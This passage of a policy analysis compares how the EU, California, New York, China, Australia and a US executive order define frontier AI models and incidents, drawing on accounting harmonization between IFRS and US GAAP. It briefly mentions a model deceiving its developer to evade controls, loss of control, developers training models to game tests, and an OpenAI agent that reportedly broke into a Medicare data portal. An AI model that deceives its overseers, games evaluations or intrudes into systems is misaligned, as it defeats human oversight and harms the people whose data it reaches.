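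New York amended its law to use almost the same definitions as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue.

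The test for harm also changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's earlier test as narrower than California's. That test required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), contains neither condition. It repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word.

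A critical safety incident, in both states, is any of the following:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

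California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that operates in both states will in practice work to New York's deadline.

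New York added requirements of its own. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The office may also write further rules. New York's approach resembles adopting another jurisdiction's accounting definitions while keeping local filing requirements, although this comparison is an inference.

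California's and New York's definitions could still diverge, because neither state has to wait for the other before changing its own. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them, and whether a company can tell before training begins if it will. New York's office will recommend its own changes from 2028.

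### China and Australia

China's main rules for AI models classify services by their influence on the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. They exempt models that a company develops and uses only internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Interim Measures contain no compute or revenue threshold, so a small chatbot may need an assessment even though a far more capable internal model does not.

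China also sets a pass mark, which the European and American laws don't. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that calls for testing a model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. But these tests mostly concern what a model says, including political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be highly capable of cyberattack. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. Separate rules require cybersecurity incidents to be reported within hours.

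Australia has announced duties but has not yet defined who they apply to. In July 2026 the government promised a set of national standards in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. It added plans for frontier developers on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. The break-in happened in June, and the government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

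Australia's planned safeguards would require companies to identify and manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and submit their models to independent evaluation. Companies would also have to report significant incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and update their practices as standards change. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

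Australia's planned safety duties would cover developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), which adds that there is no date for introducing the bill. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027 and notes that the thresholds remain unsettled. For now, "most technologically advanced" is the only test of who is covered. Like Europe's "high-impact capabilities", it is relative, so it follows the frontier without needing an update, but a company close behind the leaders can't be sure whether it qualifies.

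The Medicare case also shows why the definition of an incident matters. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. Read literally, the California and New York laws don't count an intrusion as a critical safety incident if it causes no deaths, injuries or enormous losses, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Australia, however, wants to be notified of this kind of event.

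### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government's threshold is secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It tells the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

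Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. It doesn't mention compute or revenue as a test. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify on that ground.

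On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies at the White House, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Coverage would then depend partly on how a company releases a model, whereas California's definition of a frontier model does not.

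Nobody outside the process can compare this threshold with another one, because the government keeps the test, the baseline and the qualifying result secret. The administration hasn't published a list of covered models either, so readers can't estimate the threshold from which models qualified. If they knew that a model scoring 60 on some public benchmark qualified and one scoring 40 didn't, they could infer that the threshold fell somewhere in between, at least if the secret test tracked the public one. A developer may learn how the government rated its own model, since the order allows officials to share assessments "as appropriate", but it can't tell from that result whether the government applied the same standard to its competitors.

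Outsiders also cannot check whether the threshold has moved. If the NSA designated fewer models next year, the models might have become less dangerous, or the agency might have raised the threshold. The accounting equivalent would be a regulator telling each company whether its profit was acceptable without disclosing how to calculate profit. This analogy is an inference, but it shows why no reconciliation statement could include the federal threshold.

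The order doesn't explain why the process is classified, so the reasons have to be inferred from the order's aims. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks or unrepaired flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on a known test. Publishing the level might also show foreign governments which abilities the NSA finds worrying, and by implication which ones it already has or can defend against.

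These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to withhold the definition. OpenAI published its definition of a Critical cyber capability in 2025 without publishing every test it would use. The argument about foreign governments applies to the definition too, but a general description of the actor, the target and the harm would reveal much less than a score.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the evaluation standards while agencies keep the final decision. This would make errors less likely without declassifying anything, but it wouldn't make the threshold comparable,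 because the assessors couldn't tell the public what they had seen.

### One model under six regimes

An invented company, Alder, shows how the tests interact. Alder is based in Texas and sells access to its closed-source model in the United States, Europe and Australia, but not in China. Its revenue last year was $600 million. It used 4 × 10^25 operations for the model's original training and another 3 × 10^25 for later training, for a total of 7 × 10^25. In safety tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and no competitor's model did better.

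The total is seven times the European threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk, and the test results would make it hard for Alder to argue otherwise. In California and New York the same model isn't a frontier model, because the total is below 10^26. Alder's revenue and the model's hacking skills don't change that. Revenue only distinguishes large developers from small ones after they have crossed the compute threshold.

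Suppose Alder now trains the model further with another 5 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26. Alder becomes a large frontier developer in both states and has to publish a framework, even though the model is no more dangerous by Alder's own measurements. If Alder's revenue were $300 million, it would still be a frontier developer but wouldn't have to publish one.

Finally, a thief copies the weights of the larger model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign of an imminent threat to life. The last column of the table shows whether Alder has to report the theft, assuming it has signed the European Code.

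| Regime | Covered at 7 × 10^25 | Covered at 1.2 × 10^26 | Must report the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 5 days |
| California | No | Yes, as a large developer | No |
| New York | No | Yes, as a large developer | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unknown | Unknown | No duty in the order |
| China | No, unless Alder offers it to the public there | No, unless Alder offers it to the public there | No, without a service there |
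| Australia (planned) | Probably | Probably | Probably |

California and New York have the same result in every column because they share definitions. They agree with Europe on the larger model but not on the theft, because both states count stolen weights only if the theft causes death or injury. Harmonizing only the compute thresholds would resolve the disagreement in the first column but not the one in the last.

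The federal answer is unknown even though Alder's test results are as strong as anyone's. Alder could ask the government, but an investor, a foreign regulator or a competitor could not learn the answer from public documents.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of frontier models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a federal threshold could apply alongside California's and New York's.

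The SAFE AI Act would have the government write the safety standards that models must meet. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. The regulator could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. This would be a threshold on the speed of progress, like Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, but legally binding. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the bill's biggest problem.

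The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. The authors think this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests the present arrangement is less voluntary in practice than on paper. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version tied coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Under such a test, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have all the duties, whereas California would exempt it from the heavier ones.

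None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, which its sponsors had outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, hadn't formally joined the new version. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by early January 2027.

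## The same word with different thresholds behind it

New York brought its AI law close to California's by copying whole definitions. Sharing a single word is less reliable, because two rule-makers can use the same word for different thresholds. For example, "probable" requires a higher likelihood under US accounting standards than under IFRS.

### "Probable" in the revenue standards

The IASB and the FASB jointly wrote their current revenue standards, IFRS 15 and ASC 606, and issued them in 2014. Under both, a company can't record revenue from a sale on credit until its contract meets certain conditions, one of which is that it is "probable" the company will collect the money it is entitled to. When judging this, the company should consider only the customer's ability and intention to pay, according to the text of IFRS 15 published by ICAB, the Bangladeshi accountancy institute.

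IFRS defines "probable" as more likely than not, meaning above 50%. US GAAP defines it as "likely to occur" and gives no number, though RevenueHub, a revenue accounting site, puts it at about 75–80%. The boards knew about the mismatch but, according to an IASB staff paper, did not expect it to have a significant practical effect. They may also have had little choice, because the American definition comes from the rules on uncertain losses, such as those from lawsuits, and changing it for revenue alone would have given US GAAP two meanings of "probable". Deloitte's *Differences Between U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards* still lists the difference.

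Suppose a company delivers a machine for $1 million on credit to a customer in financial trouble. The customer will pay either everything or nothing. The table shows the revenue the company records at delivery, with 75% as the American threshold.

| Chance of payment | Revenue under IFRS | Revenue under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | $1 million | 0 |
| 85% | $1 million | $1 million |

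If the chance of payment is 60%, the IFRS company records the full $1 million, not $600,000, because the test only determines whether the sale counts. The American company records nothing at delivery and must wait at least until it has received money it won't have to refund. The gap in profit is smaller than the gap in revenue, because the IFRS company must also deduct expected credit losses of about $400,000 as a separate expense.

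The boards were probably right that such cases are rare. Few companies deliver a million-dollar machine to a customer who may well not pay, and those that do often expect to accept less. IFRS 15 lets a company apply the test to the lower amount. A seller that expects to settle for $600,000 and is 90% sure of getting it could record that amount under either set of rules.

Elsewhere in the same standards, the boards used different words for the same level. When part of a price depends on a future event, such as a bonus for finishing early, a company can count that part only if it is "highly probable" (IFRS 15) or "probable" (ASC 606) that it won't have to reverse the revenue later. The boards chose the two phrases because they mean about the same thing. Someone comparing only the wording would therefore see a difference in the bonus rule, where there is hardly any, and miss the one in the rule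 on collecting payment.

### How accountants turn the words into percentages

Accountants who follow the same rules also disagree about what these words mean. The accounting standards boards of Australia (AASB) and Korea (KASB) surveyed people who audit or prepare company accounts. *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015) reports the preliminary results, which cover 197 Australians and 464 Koreans. Both countries use IFRS (Australia since 2005, Korea since 2011), so differences between the two groups come from the readers or the translation.

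The boards' staff found about 32 likelihood terms in IFRS and chose 14 for the survey. Respondents gave a percentage range for each term, first on its own and then in a passage from a standard. The table shows the auditors' answers for five terms presented alone. Each range runs from the average lower limit to the average upper limit.

| Term | Australian auditors: midpoint (range) | Korean auditors: midpoint (range) |
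|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 94% (90–98%) | 94% (91–98%) |
| Probable | 73% (60–87%) | 78% (68–88%) |
| Possible | 49% (33–64%) | 36% (25–46%) |
| Unlikely | 22% (9–34%) | 23% (13–32%) |
| Remote | 8% (3–13%) | 9% (5–14%) |

The auditors nearly agree about the extremes and differ most about "possible". Both groups put "probable" well above the 50% in the IFRS definition. The customer with a 60% chance of paying is at the bottom of the average Australian range and below the Korean one, so some accountants might not record a sale that IFRS requires them to record.

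Putting the words in context widened the gap between the two countries. In a passage about recording an intangible asset, the average for "probable" fell to 64% in Australia but only to 75% in Korea. Auditors in the two countries gave almost the same figure for "unlikely" on its own, but in context the Australians put it at 29% and the Koreans at 12%.

Translation caused further differences. "Virtually certain" and "reasonably certain" have the same Korean translation. In context, Australians put them at 92% and 81%, while Koreans put both at about 90%, losing a distinction that matters in English. "Remote" has two Korean translations. Koreans put one at 10% in a passage about assets and the other at 27% in a passage about disclosing liabilities, while Australians put "remote" at 9% and 11% in the same passages. The change of translation probably explains much of the Korean increase, although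 the change of subject may have contributed.

The survey also suggests that IFRS has more terms than its readers can tell apart. Statistical tests on the Australian answers found no clear difference between "probable", "more likely", "likely" and "reasonably possible", and sorted the 14 terms into only about seven levels. Standard-setters seem no better at this than other readers. In a 1997 study that AASB and KASB cite, New Zealand's standard-setters also disagreed about the terms.

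In an earlier study, *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter tried to separate the effect of translation from that of language and culture. They surveyed American accountants in English, one group of German-speaking accountants in German and another in English. A difference between the two German-speaking groups would probably come from translation, while a difference between the Americans and the German speakers who read the same English words would have to come from something else, such as professional culture. Doupnik and Richter found both effects, but the cultural one was more widespread. Doupnik et al. later compared American and German accountants and found that the Germans were usually more conservative, including in how they interpreted "probable" in a variety of accounting contexts. Better translation would therefore solve only part of the problem.

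These studies measure only how accountants answer a questionnaire. When they prepare actual accounts, a firm's manual or a senior colleague's review may make their decisions more alike than their answers.

The final version of the Korean-Australian study came out in 2016. It recommended that the IASB use fewer likelihood terms and write guidance on what they mean, according to Disclosure Hub's *Eye of the beholder* (2016).

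### "Significant", "meaningful" and "severe"

AI thresholds depend on similar words. Anthropic's lower biological threshold applies to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and OpenAI's High level applies to models that give novices "meaningful" assistance. Applying the accounting studies to these words is an inference, but the problem is likely worse in AI because "significant help" has no scale. Readers can at least put a percentage on "probable", but with "significant help" they first have to decide what to measure.

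Tests of Claude Mythos Preview show why the choice of measure matters. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that chemical weapons experts found Mythos Preview good at bringing together the scientific literature, which would save an attacker time. But it sometimes made reasoning mistakes that would have caused the attempt to fail. The help could therefore be significant in terms of time saved, even if it might barely change the chance of ending up with a working weapon.

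Definitions of "severe" are easier to compare because deaths and money can be counted, but the numbers differ widely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says developers have no standard numerical definition and gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies.

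| Source | Term | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Catastrophic potential | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| California | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
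| Google DeepMind | Severe scale | No figure in the threshold | No figure in the threshold |

A cyberattack that killed nobody but destroyed $50 billion of property in one incident would meet the financial threshold in the British, Californian and Frontier Model Forum definitions, but not in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording is unclear on whether the attack would meet its threshold.

### Anthropic's upper biological threshold

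In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the wording of one of its thresholds did not match what the company meant. The threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic wrote that this wording, taken "at face value", already applied to Opus 4.7 and "many models".

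Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold. It argued that such a literal reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. It also wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold.

The revision came in version 3.3 of the policy, and the system card for Opus 4.8 shows the old and new wording side by side. The test now depends on whether a model can stand in for rare experts, rather than on how much it helps. A model that saves an expert several weeks of reading no longer qualifies for that reason alone.

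Anthropic describes the change as a clarification and says its earlier arguments that particular models were below the threshold still hold. Its reasoning about Mythos Preview is good evidence for this. Anthropic had placed that model below the old threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Those weaknesses are reasons to doubt that a model can replace a leading scientist, so Anthropic seems to have been applying something like the new test already.

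The revised threshold requires a much more capable model, but it also lowers the amount of harm required. The old wording referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording includes weapons with comparable consequences. A model that could replace the experts needed for a weapon as harmful as COVID-19, but no worse, would meet the new threshold but arguably not the old one.

The more worrying problem for harmonization is that Anthropic's published wording was a poor guide to the test it applied. An analyst comparing the companies' policies in early April would have concluded that Anthropic's upper threshold was low enough for many existing models to cross, but the system card published later that month showed otherwise. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this gap. Other developers may have similar gaps that they haven't described.

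The new wording leaves some questions open. It doesn't specify how reliably a model must do the specialist's work, so a model that succeeds half as often as the specialist could fall on either side of the threshold. Anthropic also kept "significantly help" in the lower threshold.

### What glossaries settle

Shared definitions are only a partial remedy, because officials who agree on what a large language model is can still disagree about which ones are dangerous. The European Union and the United States published a joint list of 65 AI terms in 2023 and expanded it the following year. The list helps officials on both sides mean the same thing by terms such as "machine learning" and "large language model".

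The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 also defines basic AI terms, including "AI system". ISO and IEC's guidance on AI risk builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, risk can include good effects and depends on whose objectives are considered. The EU's AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European definition is closer to what AI developers mean and identifies two quantities for them to consider, but neither definition sets a threshold for how much risk is too much.

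The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy comes closest to addressing the thresholds themselves. It covers three areas of danger (weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models), and every member's framework covers at least two of them. The taxonomy also groups different names for the same idea, classing both Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" and Google's "Critical Capability Levels" as enabling capability thresholds.

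Once a model crosses such a threshold, the second test is whether the developer's safeguards are good enough to continue. The taxonomy lists the members' phrases for this test without reconciling them. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. The three adverbs may describe the same standard or different ones.

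The taxonomy also leaves the baseline to each developer. Meta compares a model with whatever already exists, while Anthropic compares it with a fixed year. Meta's approach can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success, and five successive models each add one percentage point. Each model may seem to add no meaningful risk compared with the one before it, but together they double the chance to 10%. Developers could adopt every definition in the taxonomy and still disagree about whether the fifth model had crossed a threshold.

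### Why rule-makers keep vague words

The best argument for vague words is that numbers go out of date. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions with images, human experts scored 22% on average. Anthropic treats that score as a sign of notable ability. Opus 4.8 scored 47%, Opus 4.7 scored 50% and Mythos Preview scored 57%, so all three would have crossed a threshold set at the expert average. The test also doesn't measure whether an attacker has the laboratory skills to use the answers. A developer that defines its threshold in words can switch to a harder test without rewriting its policy.

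When a threshold is an exact number, people can also arrange to stay just below it. Under the old American rules on leases, a company had to treat a lease much like a purchase if the present value of the payments reached 90% of the asset's value. Companies designed leases that came to 89%, which kept the debt off their balance sheets. An AI developer could similarly train a model with slightly less computation than a legal threshold.

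A numerical threshold does not remove judgement. Disclosure Hub points out that two economists can agree on what the likelihood of a recession means and still disagree about whether one is coming. Similarly, a seller that needs a 75% chance of payment to record revenue can persuade itself that a doubtful customer has a 76% chance of paying.

These are good reasons not to put a permanent number in a definition, but weaker reasons to publish no numbers. Anthropic already publishes some numbers without fixing them in its definitions. For two long virology tasks, it regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and it published Opus 4.8's scores of 0.77 and 0.89. Readers can dispute the 0.80 threshold, which they can't do with a word like "significantly".

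The staff of the Korean and Australian accounting standards boards suggested a compromise in which standard-setters would use a small set of approved terms, with guidance on their meaning, and depart from it only in exceptional cases. AI developers could do the same for uplift, although this is an inference from the accounting study. They might agree on three or four words, illustrate each with test results that would and wouldn't qualify, and update the examples as the tests change. Each company could still choose which word triggers its safeguards.

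An inexpensive survey could show how much evaluators at several companies disagree now. They could read the same test results and say whether the model gives a novice "significant" or "meaningful" help. They should also say how they measured help, since two evaluators might give the same answer when one is thinking of time saved and the other of the chance of success.

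## Reconciliation statements

Rule-makers who won't change their wording can still make companies show how much the differences between their rules affect reported figures. Until 2007 the SEC required this of foreign companies listed in the United States, unless they already used US GAAP. In their annual reports on Form 20-F, these companies could use their home country's accounting rules, but they had to add one statement reconciling profit to the US GAAP figure and another doing the same for equity. The starting and final figures in each statement describe the same company in the same year, so the gap comes from the rules alone. Gebhardt (1999), in *The Evolution of Global Standards of Accounting*, therefore treats the statements as a unique source for identifying which differences between rules are large enough to matter.

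### Daimler-Benz in 1993

The best-known case is Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars and then Germany's largest industrial company. For 1993 it had a profit of 615 million German marks under German rules and a loss of 1,839 million marks under US GAAP (Logue and Seward, 2000, *Anatomy of a Governance Transformation*).

Daimler-Benz wanted access to American investors, but its talks with the SEC were deadlocked for three years, as Schneider (2015) recounts in *Foreign Listings and the Preeminence of U.S. Securities Exchanges*. The two sides announced an agreement in March 1993. On 5 October, Daimler-Benz became the first German company listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

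Daimler-Benz's annual report, *Positioning for the future*, reports an operating loss of DM 3.3 billion for the year, after DM 3.5 billion in restructuring costs. The German accounts still showed a profit because they included large one-time gains. The biggest, DM 2.6 billion before tax, came from changes in the company's accounting methods. Daimler-Benz had moved its German accounts as close to US GAAP as German law allowed, and some of the provisions it had built up under the old methods were no longer necessary.

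A provision is an amount a company sets aside for a future cost. Setting it aside reduces profit, and releasing it later increases profit. German law allowed much larger provisions than US GAAP did, so a German company could move profit from good years to bad ones.

| | Good year | Bad year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit without a provision | 300 | −50 | 250 |
| Profit with a provision of 100, released in the bad year | 200 | 50 | 250 |

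The second row turns a loss into a profit without any change in the business. Something similar happened at Daimler-Benz, whose next annual report, *People are our future*, explains that the US figure for 1993 left out non-recurring income. The two results differ by DM 2,454 million, which is close to the DM 2.6 billion gain. The match is partly a coincidence, because the gain is pre-tax and other adjustments also affected the total.

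In its annual reports for 1993 and 1995, Daimler-Benz explained each type of adjustment. The main ones were as follows.

| Line | German rules | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Broad provisions for possible losses | Much narrower provisions |
| Goodwill (the extra paid for a business above the value of its assets) | Deduct from equity at once, or spread the cost, usually over 5 to 15 years | Spread the cost over up to 40 years |
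| Sale of a business | Gain counts when the parties sign | Gain counts when the money arrives |
| Pensions | Fixed interest rate of 6% | Actual interest rates and expected pay rises |
| Currencies and financial instruments | Only unrealized losses count | Unrealized gains count too |
| Deferred taxes | Assets only from combining the group's accounts | Assets also from valuation differences and past tax losses |

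Comparing only the rules can overstate how much the figures will differ. Under German rules, companies record the profit on a long-term contract when the work is finished, while under US GAAP they generally record it as the work proceeds. But most of Daimler-Benz's contracts provided for part payments and let it record part of the profit along the way, so the adjustment for this difference was immaterial.

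The provisions line also increased equity under US GAAP by DM 5.8 billion. Because equity includes everything a company has set aside over the years, while profit includes only the current year's change, Daimler-Benz could look less profitable but wealthier under US GAAP than under German rules.

American readers mostly saw that year's loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) gave only the figure under US rules, $1.08 billion. Gebhardt writes that the reversal from profit to loss had a technical explanation that at least some analysts fully understood, and warns against using such figures to judge a company or a set of rules without studying the individual lines of the reconciliation.

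### BASF's statement line by line

BASF, a German chemical company, prepared a more typical statement. Gebhardt reproduces its figures for 1998, in millions of marks.

| Line | Profit | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Under German rules | 3,324 | 25,268 |
| Interest during construction | +69 | +881 |
| Securities at market value | −3 | +173 |
| Pensions | −66 | +1,231 |
| Other adjustments | +109 | +457 |
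| Deferred taxes | +55 | −738 |
| Minority interests | −24 | −76 |
| Under US GAAP | 3,464 | 27,196 |

When BASF borrows money to build a plant, US GAAP requires it to add the interest during construction to the cost of the plant and spread it over the plant's life. In its German accounts, BASF treated the interest as an immediate expense. The adjustment added DM 69 million to profit in 1998 and DM 881 million to equity. The equity figure is larger because it also reflects interest from earlier years. The reconciliation has a line for securities because German rules didn't allow BASF to value them above what it had paid.

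The pension line is positive for equity, because US GAAP required smaller provisions for employee benefits, and negative for profit, because it produced a higher cost in 1998. Deferred taxes usually offset part of the other lines, because a company with more profit will eventually owe more tax. They do so here for equity, but the line is positive for profit, probably because it also includes tax benefits from past losses, which German practice did not count. Minority interests are the part of the adjustments that belongs to outside owners of BASF's subsidiaries.

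In total, profit was 4.2% higher under US GAAP and equity 7.6% higher. These percentages understate how far apart the rules were, because BASF had already changed some of its German methods at the start of 1998, choosing the options closest to US GAAP. Daimler-Benz did the same in 1993, and Gebhardt notes that companies tend to spread such changes over several years. So companies that had to publish the gap between their German and US figures also reduced it, without any change in the standards.

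A small difference in profit can also result from large adjustments that offset each other. Hoechst, another German chemical company, used the international standards of the time. Its 1998 profit was DM 1,895 million under those standards and DM 1,860 million under US GAAP, a difference of less than 2%. The reconciliation statement contains DM 354 million of increases and DM 389 million of decreases. In 1997 the adjustments didn't offset each other as closely, and profit was DM 1,343 million under the international standards but DM 377 million under US GAAP. Gebhardt reports that studies found no material difference in profit for about a third or more of the companies that filed reconciliations, often because of such offsetting.

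### Why the SEC dropped the requirement

In June 2007 the SEC's commissioners voted unanimously to propose exempting companies that use IFRS from the reconciliation requirement, and they adopted the exemption later that year. They did so because more countries were adopting IFRS and the IASB and the FASB were converging their standards. SEC staff had also reviewed the annual reports of more than 100 foreign companies that used IFRS, according to Investment Executive's *SEC considers change to financial filing requirements*. IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses reconciliations* (2006) reports that Paul Atkins, then a commissioner, had called consistent application of IFRS an "essential prerequisite" for ending the requirement. He also noted that the European Union had extended its own exemption for American companies, and thought a new European requirement would set back mutual recognition.

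In its proposal, the SEC (2007) limited the exemption to companies that used the English-language version of IFRS as published by the IASB. A company that used a national version with a carve-out would still have to reconcile its accounts. According to Compliance Week (2007), the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, also wanted auditors to confirm that a company had followed the IASB's text, to avoid "a multiplicity of standards".

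The SEC's condition that companies not use local versions of the standards partly made up for the loss of reconciliation statements. Those statements had let investors cope with any number of national rulebooks, because each one converted a company's figures to US GAAP. Without them, investors had to learn a second set of rules, which was reasonable only if there was only one such set.

Critics told the SEC that it was acting too early, since the two sets of standards still differed, and that the IASB had no independent source of funding. Some also expected regulators to lose interest in convergence. Commissioner Roel Campos rejected that argument and predicted "huge benefits for convergence". The boards finished several joint standards after 2007, including the revenue standard, but began to wind down their joint work in 2013. The SEC's decision may have contributed to this, though the timing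 alone can't show it.

### Whether investors lost anything

Researchers usually test whether investors use a figure by looking at share prices. They first measure how much a company's profit under home-country accounting rules explains the variation in share returns, and then add the reconciliation amounts. If adding the amounts explains more of the variation, researchers call them "value relevant". Gebhardt's review of studies from the 1990s found rather weak evidence that reconciliations added anything.

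He also doubts that the method can settle the question, because adding any variable to such a calculation tends to explain a little more. A reconciliation amount may also look useful only because the researcher left out the same information given elsewhere in the accounts, such as in a footnote on goodwill. A related study by Harris, Lang and Moeller compared German companies with similar American ones, using about 1,000 observations from each country. Reported earnings explained 7% of the variation in returns in both groups. Gebhardt found this surprising, because German accounting was designed mainly to determine how much profit a company could distribute rather than to inform shareholders.

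Later studies looked at companies that used IFRS. *The European-U.S. "GAAP Gap"* (Henry, Lin and Yang, 2009) examined the reconciliations of 75 companies from the European Union for 2004 to 2006. The gap between their IFRS and U.S. GAAP figures narrowed over those years, but most companies still had one. *Does eliminating the Form 20-F reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP have capital market consequences?* (Kim, Li and Li, 2012) found that ending the requirement had no significant effect on how easily investors could trade the shares, the companies' cost of equity or the accuracy of analysts' forecasts.

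These results suggest that investors lost little in 2007. But IFRS and US GAAP were already much closer by then than German and American rules had been in 1993, so reconciliation may still be useful when rules are far apart. In 1995 Daimler-Benz reported that leading analysts relied mainly on its US figures for their recommendations. The company had an interest in presenting its listing as a success, but the claim is plausible because its German and US results differed so much.

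Some accountants think that ending the reconciliation requirement deprived standard-setters of useful evidence. Jack Ciesielski, who founded an accounting research firm, told Ho in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* that reconciliations gave "first-rate evidence" of how close the two sets of standards were in practice. Even if the boards consult each other on every new standard, they can't know how well the standards match until companies apply both to the same transactions. A study of share prices would not detect the loss of this evidence, because it affects the people who write the rules, and affects investors only years later, if at all. Dennis Beresford, a former chair of the FASB, also wants the SEC to consider bringing the requirement back, since convergence "no longer seems to be an imperative".

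### The dispute over IASB funding

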